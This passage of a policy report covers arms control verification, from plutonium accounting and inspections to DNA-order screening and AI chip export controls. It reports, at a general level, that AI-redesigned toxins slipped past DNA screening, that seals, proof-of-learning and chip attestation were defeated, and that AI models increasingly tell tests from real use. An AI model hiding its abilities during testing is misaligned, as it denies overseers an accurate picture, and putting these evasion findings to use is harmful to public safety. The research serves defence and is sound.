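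The coding also depends heavily on judgement. Vaynman and Volpe score chemical technology and modern biotechnology identically: both have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and both are used narrowly by armed forces and widely by industry. Yet they put chemistry in the detection zone, where they expect inspections, and biotechnology in the dead zone, where they expect failure. They justify placing chemistry in the detection zone by the narrow military role of chemical weapons, but biological weapons have a narrow military role too. Chemical weapons are subject to one of the most thorough inspection systems ever created, so putting chemistry in the dead zone as well would conflict with the prediction of failure there.

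Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the theory allows for both success and failure in the middle zones. Both the chemical weapons ban and the collapse of missile talks in 1964 count as strong support.

### Technologies that change zone

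Long-range rockets became easier to control. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme and the Soviet missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. When the two governments discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the United States therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the end of the decade, missiles were going into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites with a lot of equipment. In a 1971 estimate, the Americans easily told the two apart. The following year, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced limits on missiles without any inspections.

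The two studies explain this success differently, though Vaynman is an author of both. The 2019 article credits satellite surveillance, which let each side count the other's missiles. The 2023 article argues that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart, and that this had little to do with better satellites. Both changes probably helped, but they happened at about the same time, so comparing one failed negotiation with one successful one cannot show which mattered more.

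Space technology, by contrast, became harder to control as it developed. American officials were confident in the 1960s that they could spot a bomb in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons there, has no provisions for checking satellites. During the 1970s satellites gained many more military and commercial uses, and spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, so a craft built to repair a satellite could also sabotage one. When the superpowers began discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. Talks failed in 1978-79, in 1981-82 and again in 1987-89. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration gave both reasons the theory predicts, which were that many ordinary spacecraft could serve as weapons and that inspecting them would reveal too much.

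The contrast between the missile and anti-satellite talks is the best evidence in the study, because politics cannot easily explain it. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty on missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons made no progress. In 1987 they accepted intrusive inspections for medium-range missiles but still could not agree on anti-satellite weapons. The two governments were equally hostile in both sets of talks, so the outcomes must have differed because of the weapons, or at least because of how much each government wanted to limit them.

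Vaynman and Volpe also place biotechnology in the dead zone from 1953, when the molecular biology revolution began, and drones from 2006, as cheap commercial models spread. (Firearms, the fifth technology to change, became easier to distinguish after 1840 but also much more common.) Before entering the dead zone, space technology had spent 13 years in an easier zone, drones 24 years and biotechnology 38. A treaty meant to last for generations may therefore outlast the conditions that made it possible to check compliance.

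A treaty can remain in force after the technology it covers becomes harder to monitor, as the Outer Space Treaty and the 1925 Geneva Protocol against using chemical and biological weapons have. This is an argument for negotiating early. But an old rule may stop restraining governments even if nobody repeals it. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon for use in orbit. Russia denied it, and no inspector could determine who was right.

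The study leaves out general manufacturing methods and components such as microprocessors because they are not weapons in themselves. Most are very widely used, and their military and civilian uses would be hard to tell apart, so including them would have added many failures to the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe thought this would overstate the support for their theory, since rivals have little reason to limit such things by mutual agreement. But CoCom restricted sales of computers and chips for decades without Soviet consent. The four zones are therefore of little use for judging controls on a chokepoint, which depend more on suppliers' cooperation than on the rival's.

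Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone. Inspectors would probably need to see how an AI system works inside to tell whether it is military or civilian, and states would refuse because they use the same methods in so many other systems. Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreeing on what states may do with such technology instead of what they may own. The drawback is that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism concerns agreements to limit military AI systems, not the supply of chips, which people can count.

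### Whether the nuclear treaty changed anyone's mind

Another kind of comparison covers many countries but only one treaty. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have sought nuclear weapons much less often than non-members, but this alone is weak evidence that the treaty works. A treaty with no effect could produce the same pattern. If 150 countries had no interest in the bomb and ten wanted it, and all 150 joined along with four of the ten, fewer than 3% of members would be seeking the bomb, compared with all six non-members. Statisticians call this a selection problem because countries choose whether to join.

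In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members of the NPT with non-members. They tried to account for differences in how willing countries were to make such commitments, which they estimated from each country's record of joining other treaties. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* draws on their work for two explanations. The treaty gives governments more information about one another, which makes cheating riskier, and domestic politics helps keep leaders to the commitment.

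The method cannot fully remove the problem, since a government that readily signs treaties on trade or human rights may still want a bomb because of a dangerous neighbour. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all ended their weapons programmes before they joined, so their compliance as members is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. The political scientist Richard Betts has argued that the treaty is a result of restraint more than a cause of it. Superpower pressure on allies also grew at about the time the treaty appeared, and its effects are hard to separate from those of membership.

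Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 earlier statistical studies of whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that their results varied and asks whether such statistics could ever answer the question. The data are thin because only about a dozen countries have seriously pursued the bomb since 1970, and nearly every country now belongs to the treaty, which leaves few non-members for comparison. The treaty probably reduced the number of weapons programmes somewhat, but nobody can say by how much.

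### How long institutions last

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the international organisations governments had created since 1815 no longer existed. *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), her paper on the causes, reports that outside shocks, such as wars, were a leading immediate cause. Organisations were more likely to end if they were new, had few members or lacked a strong central staff. On that evidence, the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate have good prospects of surviving, since both have well over a hundred members and a large permanent staff.

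However, survival is a low standard for success. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray judged that about 52% of the international economic organisations she examined were working and 10% were dead. The remaining 38% were "zombies", which still existed but made little progress towards their goals. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for arms control agreements, but the Biological Weapons Convention could reasonably be called a zombie during the Soviet biological weapons programme.

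Treaties in which rivals limited their own arsenals have had short lives:

| Treaty | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships and aircraft carriers | 1923-1936 | Japan gave notice that it would leave |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | 1972-2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | Medium-range missiles based on land | 1988-2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
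| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment | 1992-2023 | Russia withdrew and NATO members suspended it |
| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | 1994-2009 | It expired on schedule |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | 2011-2026 | It expired with no successor |

None of the six agreements lasted 32 years, although all of them limited weapons that are easy to tell from civilian goods. The NPT and the biological and chemical weapons conventions cover technologies that are hard to tell from civilian ones, yet they remain in force. The properties that help governments reach an agreement evidently do not determine how long it lasts.

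One reason may be that numerical limits reflect a particular balance of power, so either side may want to leave when the balance shifts. A ban that covers nearly everyone does not go out of date in that way, and a state that leaves it reveals its intentions. The treaties that are hardest to verify may also survive partly because they are easy to cheat on. A government that wants to break a ban on biological weapons can probably do so in secret, as the Soviet Union did, and has no need to withdraw.

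Difficulty detecting violations had little to do with the end of New START. The United States and Russia signed the treaty on 8 April 2010, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year, but the visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. No agreement now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals, for the first time in more than half a century.

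A few limits between states have lasted much longer. The Rush-Bagot agreement of 1817 restricts American and British warships on the Great Lakes and still applies between the United States and Canada, though governments have reinterpreted it several times. A 1921 convention keeps Finland's Åland Islands demilitarised. Both agreements cover a small area that neither side badly needs to arm, and the Americans and British long ago stopped being enemies. Von Neumann would presumably have said that the limits lasted because their quarrel had ended first.

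Political change can create agreements as well as end them. Vaynman argues in her 2026 book that rivals are more likely to sign an agreement when a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes them less sure of each other's intentions. States that had trusted an informal understanding then want something in writing, usually with light monitoring. States that had expected the other side to cheat start to think a deal might be worth the risk if it includes strict inspection. In late 1986, for example, Soviet officials were studying how the Iran-Contra scandal and election losses had weakened President Ronald Reagan, and in September 1987 American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The two sides signed the INF Treaty that December.

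If Vaynman is right, governments can negotiate without waiting for trust, but they cannot predict when the opportunity will come. A change of leaders does not reliably favour restraint either. New governments in Germany and Japan ended the naval limits of the 1930s, and the United States left both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Iran deal, each time within about 18 months of a new president taking office.

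## Tests of what inspection and screening can detect

An agreement between rivals is likely to last only if monitoring would catch enough of the cheating, and scientists have measured how much some methods catch. Nuclear accounting has the longest record. The IAEA uses the term "significant quantity" for the amount of material it counts as enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

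### Counting plutonium

Inspectors at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, add up the plutonium that entered, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they can find inside. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is almost never zero, because every instrument has some error and some plutonium sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste.

Japan's plant at Rokkasho would handle roughly 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year at full capacity. With a measurement uncertainty of 1%, the error in a year's accounts would be about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

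Suppose 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, and inspectors raise an alarm whenever the accounts are short by more than 132 kilograms. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about one year in twenty. If somebody stole 8 kilograms, the probability of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take about 263 kilograms, enough for 33 bombs, for the inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing.

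Closing the accounts every month helps because the plant would handle only about 667 kilograms in that time. A 1% error would be under 7 kilograms, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing a loss of 22 kilograms. But a thief who took 700 grams a month would have enough for a bomb within a year, and each month's loss would be far smaller than the error. Frequent accounting also helps less if a gauge always reads slightly low, because that error adds up instead of averaging out.

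Real plants have had discrepancies of this size. In 2003 Japan's government announced that its older plant at Tokai was short 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3% of what it had separated since 1977. Officials later cut the figure to 59 kilograms, mainly by revising their estimates of waste and radioactive decay, and the IAEA found no sign of theft. At the British plant Thorp, a broken pipe leaked about 160 kilograms of dissolved plutonium into a sealed concrete cell. The operators discovered the leak in April 2005, months after it began.

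### Cameras, seals and dust

The accounts cannot rule out theft, so inspectors also watch the routes by which plutonium could leave. Cameras record activity around stores and exits, and radiation detectors show whether a container's contents match its label. A seal should show whether anyone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent this. If the seal is intact, inspectors need not measure the contents again.

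Sealed containers are much easier to check than liquid in pipes. If a store holds 1,000 cans with a kilogram of plutonium in each, a thief must empty eight to get a significant quantity. Inspectors who open and measure 250 cans at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the eight. If they measure 83, the chance is 50%.

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied more than 200 kinds of seals and found a way to defeat every one, usually with simple tools. Many of the weaknesses came from how people used and checked the seals, and better training could correct those.

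Environmental sampling can reveal work that a government has not declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse particles that weigh far less than a billionth of a gram. In 2003 Iran delayed a visit to the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran and refurbished the building, but the samples still contained highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, and later evidence supported this explanation for much of the contamination. In 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% at Fordow, where Iran had declared enrichment to 60%. Iran attributed them to an unintended fluctuation. In both cases the samples proved that the material had been there but not why. Sampling also requires inspectors to find the site and gain access to it.

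Finished warheads are harder still to detect from a distance. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested detectors on a nuclear cruise missile aboard a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. A gamma-ray detector beside the launcher identified uranium and plutonium, and a neutron detector in a helicopter detected the warhead from tens of metres away. Inspectors can use instruments with that range to check a particular missile, but not to search a country for hidden ones.

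### Trial visits to biological plants

Accounting for material by weight would achieve little in biology. Bacteria that divide every half-hour could grow from a milligram to a kilogram in ten hours if the nutrients lasted. Governments therefore tested other methods in the 1990s, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention studied and then negotiated the protocol that failed in 2001. Canada and the Netherlands held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held a series of trials, starting with a pharmaceutical pilot plant. Britain and Brazil ran a joint visit in 1996.

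The teams toured the buildings, interviewed staff and read production records. The governments involved generally reported that experienced inspectors could judge whether a plant's equipment, safety measures and staffing fitted its stated purpose. For instance, a plant with far more fermentation capacity than its sales required would need an explanation. The hosts could protect secrets by covering labels, switching off screens and blacking out parts of documents.

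Companies worried most about samples. A drug company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a medicine efficiently, and a swab could carry living cells out of the building. Visitors might also learn the nutrient recipe, the equipment settings or the identity of an unannounced product. American firms had another reason for caution after Russian officials visited Pfizer sites in 1994 under the three-country arrangement with Britain. Russia reportedly continued to voice suspicions about one of the sites, a former wartime weapons plant, so the visit had not cleared the company.

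The trial hosts were volunteers with nothing to hide, so the visits tested whether inspectors could recognise a legitimate plant without exposing its secrets. They did not measure how often inspectors would detect prohibited work. The closest thing to a test of detection was the British and American visit to four Soviet sites in January 1991. The visitors saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, and a scientist told them that his institute was working on smallpox, which his superiors denied. They left convinced, but without proof, that the Soviet Union had a weapons programme. The team had known where to look only because Pasechnik had defected.

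Project Bacchus suggests that a small germ factory might be hard to detect. In 1999 and 2000, a US Defense Department agency had a team build a working one in Nevada with commercial equipment. The team made harmless relatives of anthrax, and its purchases apparently raised no suspicion.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often buy DNA instead of making it. The customer sends the sequence as a computer file, and a careful company compares it with a database of dangerous genes and checks who the customer is before making the DNA. DNA suppliers are therefore a chokepoint, and researchers can test their screening with far more examples than any weapons inspector will see.

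The easiest test uses unaltered genes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, gave six screening programs 999 short sequences, half from regulated germs and half from harmless organisms. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that every program caught at least 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified at least 97% of the whole set correctly. A majority vote among the six would have classified all 999 correctly. Most of the mistakes came from disagreements about definitions, such as whether a gene that helps a germ survive in the body counts as dangerous if harmless bacteria have a version too. But NIST had deliberately chosen clear cases, and several of the program developers helped to write the paper.

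False alarms matter because real attacks are rare. The six programs flagged harmless sequences in about 1% of checks. At that rate, a company that screened 100,000 harmless sequences a year would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms. Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker, had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Staff who see almost nothing but false alarms may eventually dismiss a real one.

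A harder test appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2025. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available AI software to redesign harmful proteins, then tested the results on four screening programs that DNA companies use. They produced about 76,000 designs based on 72 proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin (Science News, *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*). The programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but were unreliable on the redesigned ones. One program caught only about 23% of the redesigned proteins (Ticong, 2025, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*).

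The developers then updated most of the programs. According to Ticong, average detection rose to 72% of all the designs. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that it reached 97% of the designs that computer models judged most likely to work. The second figure is more relevant to safety, because a protein has to work to be a weapon. The programs still missed about 3% of the designs in that group.

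Nobody made any of these proteins, so many of the 3% may not work in practice. Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig told heise online's *Study* that this was a weakness of the research and that making such a protein would still take a great deal of expertise. A later laboratory study, using harmless proteins, suggested that the design software could not yet reliably produce proteins that both worked and differed enough to escape detection by the updated programs.

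*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reported a more demanding test of the four updated programs. Two performed well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. On one of the harder parts, the programs scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, getting 75% of each right would score 0.5, and getting 90% of each right would score 0.8. The researchers concluded that the updated programs work against today's widely used design software, but that better design software could make them ineffective.

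The proposed replacement would predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, suggest starting with toxins, because scientists understand them relatively well. A specialised model would try to rule out one specific danger, such as a protein attacking ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines. If it could not do so confidently, a person would review the order. Abel and colleagues think this is achievable with current methods, but nobody has a version ready for routine use. Training the models would also require data that an attacker would want, showing which changes leave a toxin dangerous.

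All these results come from tests of software alone, but a company must also use the software, read the result and act on it. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Companies may supply regulated sequences to customers they trust, so a shipment is not always a mistake, but a rate that high is hard to reconcile with the software's test scores.

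### Screening rules in late 2026

Screening is still largely voluntary. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or legislation, most of it still based on lists of known germs.

The American screening rules were confusing for much of the year. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that the Trump administration dropped the previous government's screening framework in 2025 and promised a stronger one. On 2 October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that a federal standard would require companies from 13 October to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, but that the promised guidance had not appeared. Companies would then have had to meet a standard for which, according to Wittmann and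 colleagues, no deployable software existed.

The newest American DNA screening policy covers federally funded science, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend it. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require action on screening, and the House has a narrower bill. In June the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening.

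About 34% of the world's DNA providers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, so an American law would leave customers many other suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign companies might adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that the funder Sentinel Bio would count it as success if, by 2030, more than 80% of companies screened both orders and customers and 90% of them passed realistic tests.

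### Checking limits on AI training

Nobody has yet verified an international limit on AI training, so the evidence concerns separate parts of verification. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They want governments to find existing AI chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and to track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Inspectors would stay at registered data centres and check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Interviews with researchers would help enforce the treaty's ban on some kinds of research.

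In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose building some of the limits into the hardware. A chip might stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence code, or might exchange data at full speed only with a small, fixed group of other chips. They acknowledge that some of these measures, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready for use.

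Satellites can find the largest data centres but might miss one big enough to break the treaty. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that lower speed, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. They would need roughly 1.4 megawatts including cooling, which an ordinary commercial building might use. A centre with 100,000 chips would need a hundred times as much power and would be very hard to hide. Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on the chip register, but some chips have already been smuggled and can't be traced through sales records.

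| Method | What people have demonstrated | What exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Manufacturers number their chips and record sales | A worldwide register that includes chips already sold |
| Data-centre inspection | Auditors can visit a site and count its equipment | A method, accepted by rival states, for checking what the chips are doing |
| On-chip reporting | Some chips can vouch for their identity and software | Reports that stay reliable when a hostile government owns the chip |
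| Interviews | Nuclear and biological inspectors have learned a great deal from staff | Interviews that enforce a ban on AI research |
| Intelligence | Satellites can spot very large data centres | Reliable detection of sites with a thousand chips or fewer |

In 2021 researchers proposed "proof of learning", a way to check how a model was trained. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and an inspector repeats selected steps to see whether the results match the copies. Others soon showed how to forge the proof. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud later developed a method that caught the forgeries they tried, but they tested it on models far smaller than those a treaty would limit.

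On-chip reporting has had a similar setback. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove what software they are running. The keys also let the team make false claims about work on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack required physical access to the machines. Chip makers often exclude such attacks from their security guarantees, but a government that wanted to cheat would have physical access to the machines in its own data centres.

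### Why test results go out of date

Tests of nuclear inspection go out of date slowly because plutonium does not change and better instruments mostly help the inspector. Screening software has to detect threats that keep changing, and the programs in the *Science* study were adequate only until cheap design software arrived. The study's team began work around October 2023 and published two years later, after the developers had prepared updates. Within another nine months, the harder test had exposed weaknesses in two of the updated programs.

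Publishing test results can also help attackers. Wittmann and colleagues withheld part of their data, and a non-profit organisation decides who may see it. Sentinel Bio wants outsiders to remain unsure which DNA companies would let a dangerous order through, but that uncertainty also makes it harder for honest customers and lawmakers to identify careless companies.

A limit on AI training would become less effective as methods improved, even if every inspection worked perfectly. The 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would need about five years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. If methods improved for four years at the rate they cite, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 22 days. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that a growing share of progress comes from refining models after their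 initial training and from letting them compute for longer before answering. An inspector who checked only for large training runs would miss some of this progress.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less computation than before. The panel would have to measure that ability reliably, which is becoming harder. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

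## Controls on AI chips and models as they work today

Developers train a leading AI model on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which very few companies can make. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. A country that loses access to this supply chain therefore cannot replace it quickly, which makes the chips a chokepoint.

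Chips matter because a model's abilities depend heavily on computing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of more than 95% between the computation used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. A correlation that strong usually comes from comparing models of very different sizes, so it is less useful for comparing two models of similar size. Better methods can also partly make up for having fewer chips.

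### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules about every seven months.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | It widens the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market |
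| December 2024 | It adds the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would require licences for chips in most of the world |
| April 2025 | It stops sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, but lets them resume in July |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | It begins to consider sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China |
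| November 2026 | It restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, despite reversals. The biggest reversal began in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a Hopper chip older than its Blackwell generation, to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could send China no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff on them.

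Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as good for American technology. He also pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

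The Chinese government limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip because it wanted companies to use Chinese processors. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November, it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

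### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

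The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. Chip sellers must find out who their customers' customers are, and if a data centre will not tell them, BIS presumes the sellers know about any violation. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made in foreign factories.

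The limit still allows a sizeable model. Running at 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would take about 38 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the maximum under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. But a developer who wanted 10,000 chips or more would need a licensed supplier. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips are not exported.

BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, and it now says the 2023 rule already covered some of this renting. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, as WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies may challenge the new interpretation, particularly because BIS had previously asked Congress for a law giving it this power.

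Smuggling is harder to measure. In a 2025 publication for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Given that range, smuggling could have been a minor or major source of supply. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department has faced criticism for not putting Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

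### Whether the chip controls worked

Some of the best evidence of which chips Chinese developers use comes from their models. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which a chip generates by dividing the work among its processors. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processors and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so the two generations leave different patterns in the numbers. Traces of the pattern survive training, and anyone can look for them if the developer publishes the finished model's numbers, called its weights.

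Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. In a test on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, the method was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

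The matches show which chips produced the starting numbers, and it is reasonable to infer that the same kind of chip did the training. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* makes clear that the matches do not show where the chips were or whether anybody broke the law. The developers could have rented Blackwell chips abroad. Either way, the ban on selling these chips to China apparently did not stop four leading Chinese developers from using them.

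The controls could still have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Chinese officials have lobbied against further restrictions, much as the Soviet Union lobbied against CoCom. Scarcity may also limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve more than it limits the quality of the company's best model. If so, comparing the best models would understate the controls' effect.

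Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Chinese developers trail American ones, but they may also have less money and a different pool of talent to hire from. The Chinese government turned away H200 chips that its companies wanted, presumably because it thought protecting Chinese chipmakers was worth some delay in AI. If those chipmakers catch up, the controls will have gained several years but created a competitor, as happened with American satellites.

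The American government may also intend to withhold each chip from China only temporarily. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump suggested in November 2026 that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This would keep China a generation behind but would not permanently deny it anything a Blackwell chip can do.

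### Frontier targets and fixed capabilities

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two possible targets for AI controls. A frontier target covers the best systems at a given time, as when a government wants to limit how many countries can train them. A fixed-capability target covers a set level of performance, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Chip controls can help with a frontier target because the most advanced systems keep needing more computing power. They become less useful against a fixed capability, which gets cheaper to achieve every year.

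Toner imagines a world in which better technology keeps reducing the uranium needed for a bomb. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear weapons have not developed this way, but she thinks a laptop with a good gaming chip can often do, within only a couple of years, what once needed a world-class computing cluster.

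A simple formula shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a capability costs *C* today, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*r*ᵗ, so it comes within a budget *B* after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*) years.

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If the price of computation stays the same, a model that costs $100 million to train comes within reach of smaller budgets after the following times:

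| Budget | *r* = 3 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

The spread matters a great deal in practice because a government might be able to build new vaccine factories in six years but probably not in 20 months. Chips also get cheaper for the same work, so dollar costs should fall somewhat faster than the table implies. But the estimates come mostly from tests of general ability, and the cost of a particular dangerous skill might fall more slowly.

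The same formula gives the delay that a chip control can cause. If smuggling or secrecy doubles the price a terrorist group pays for computing power, the group must wait another ln(2)/ln(*r*) years. That is about eight months when *r* is 3, four months when it is 10, and two months when it is 60. Even a tenfold price increase would delay the group by only 25, 12 and 7 months respectively. Chip controls alone are therefore a weak defence against a fixed capability, unless they can keep chips from the group at any price.

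### How far open models trail

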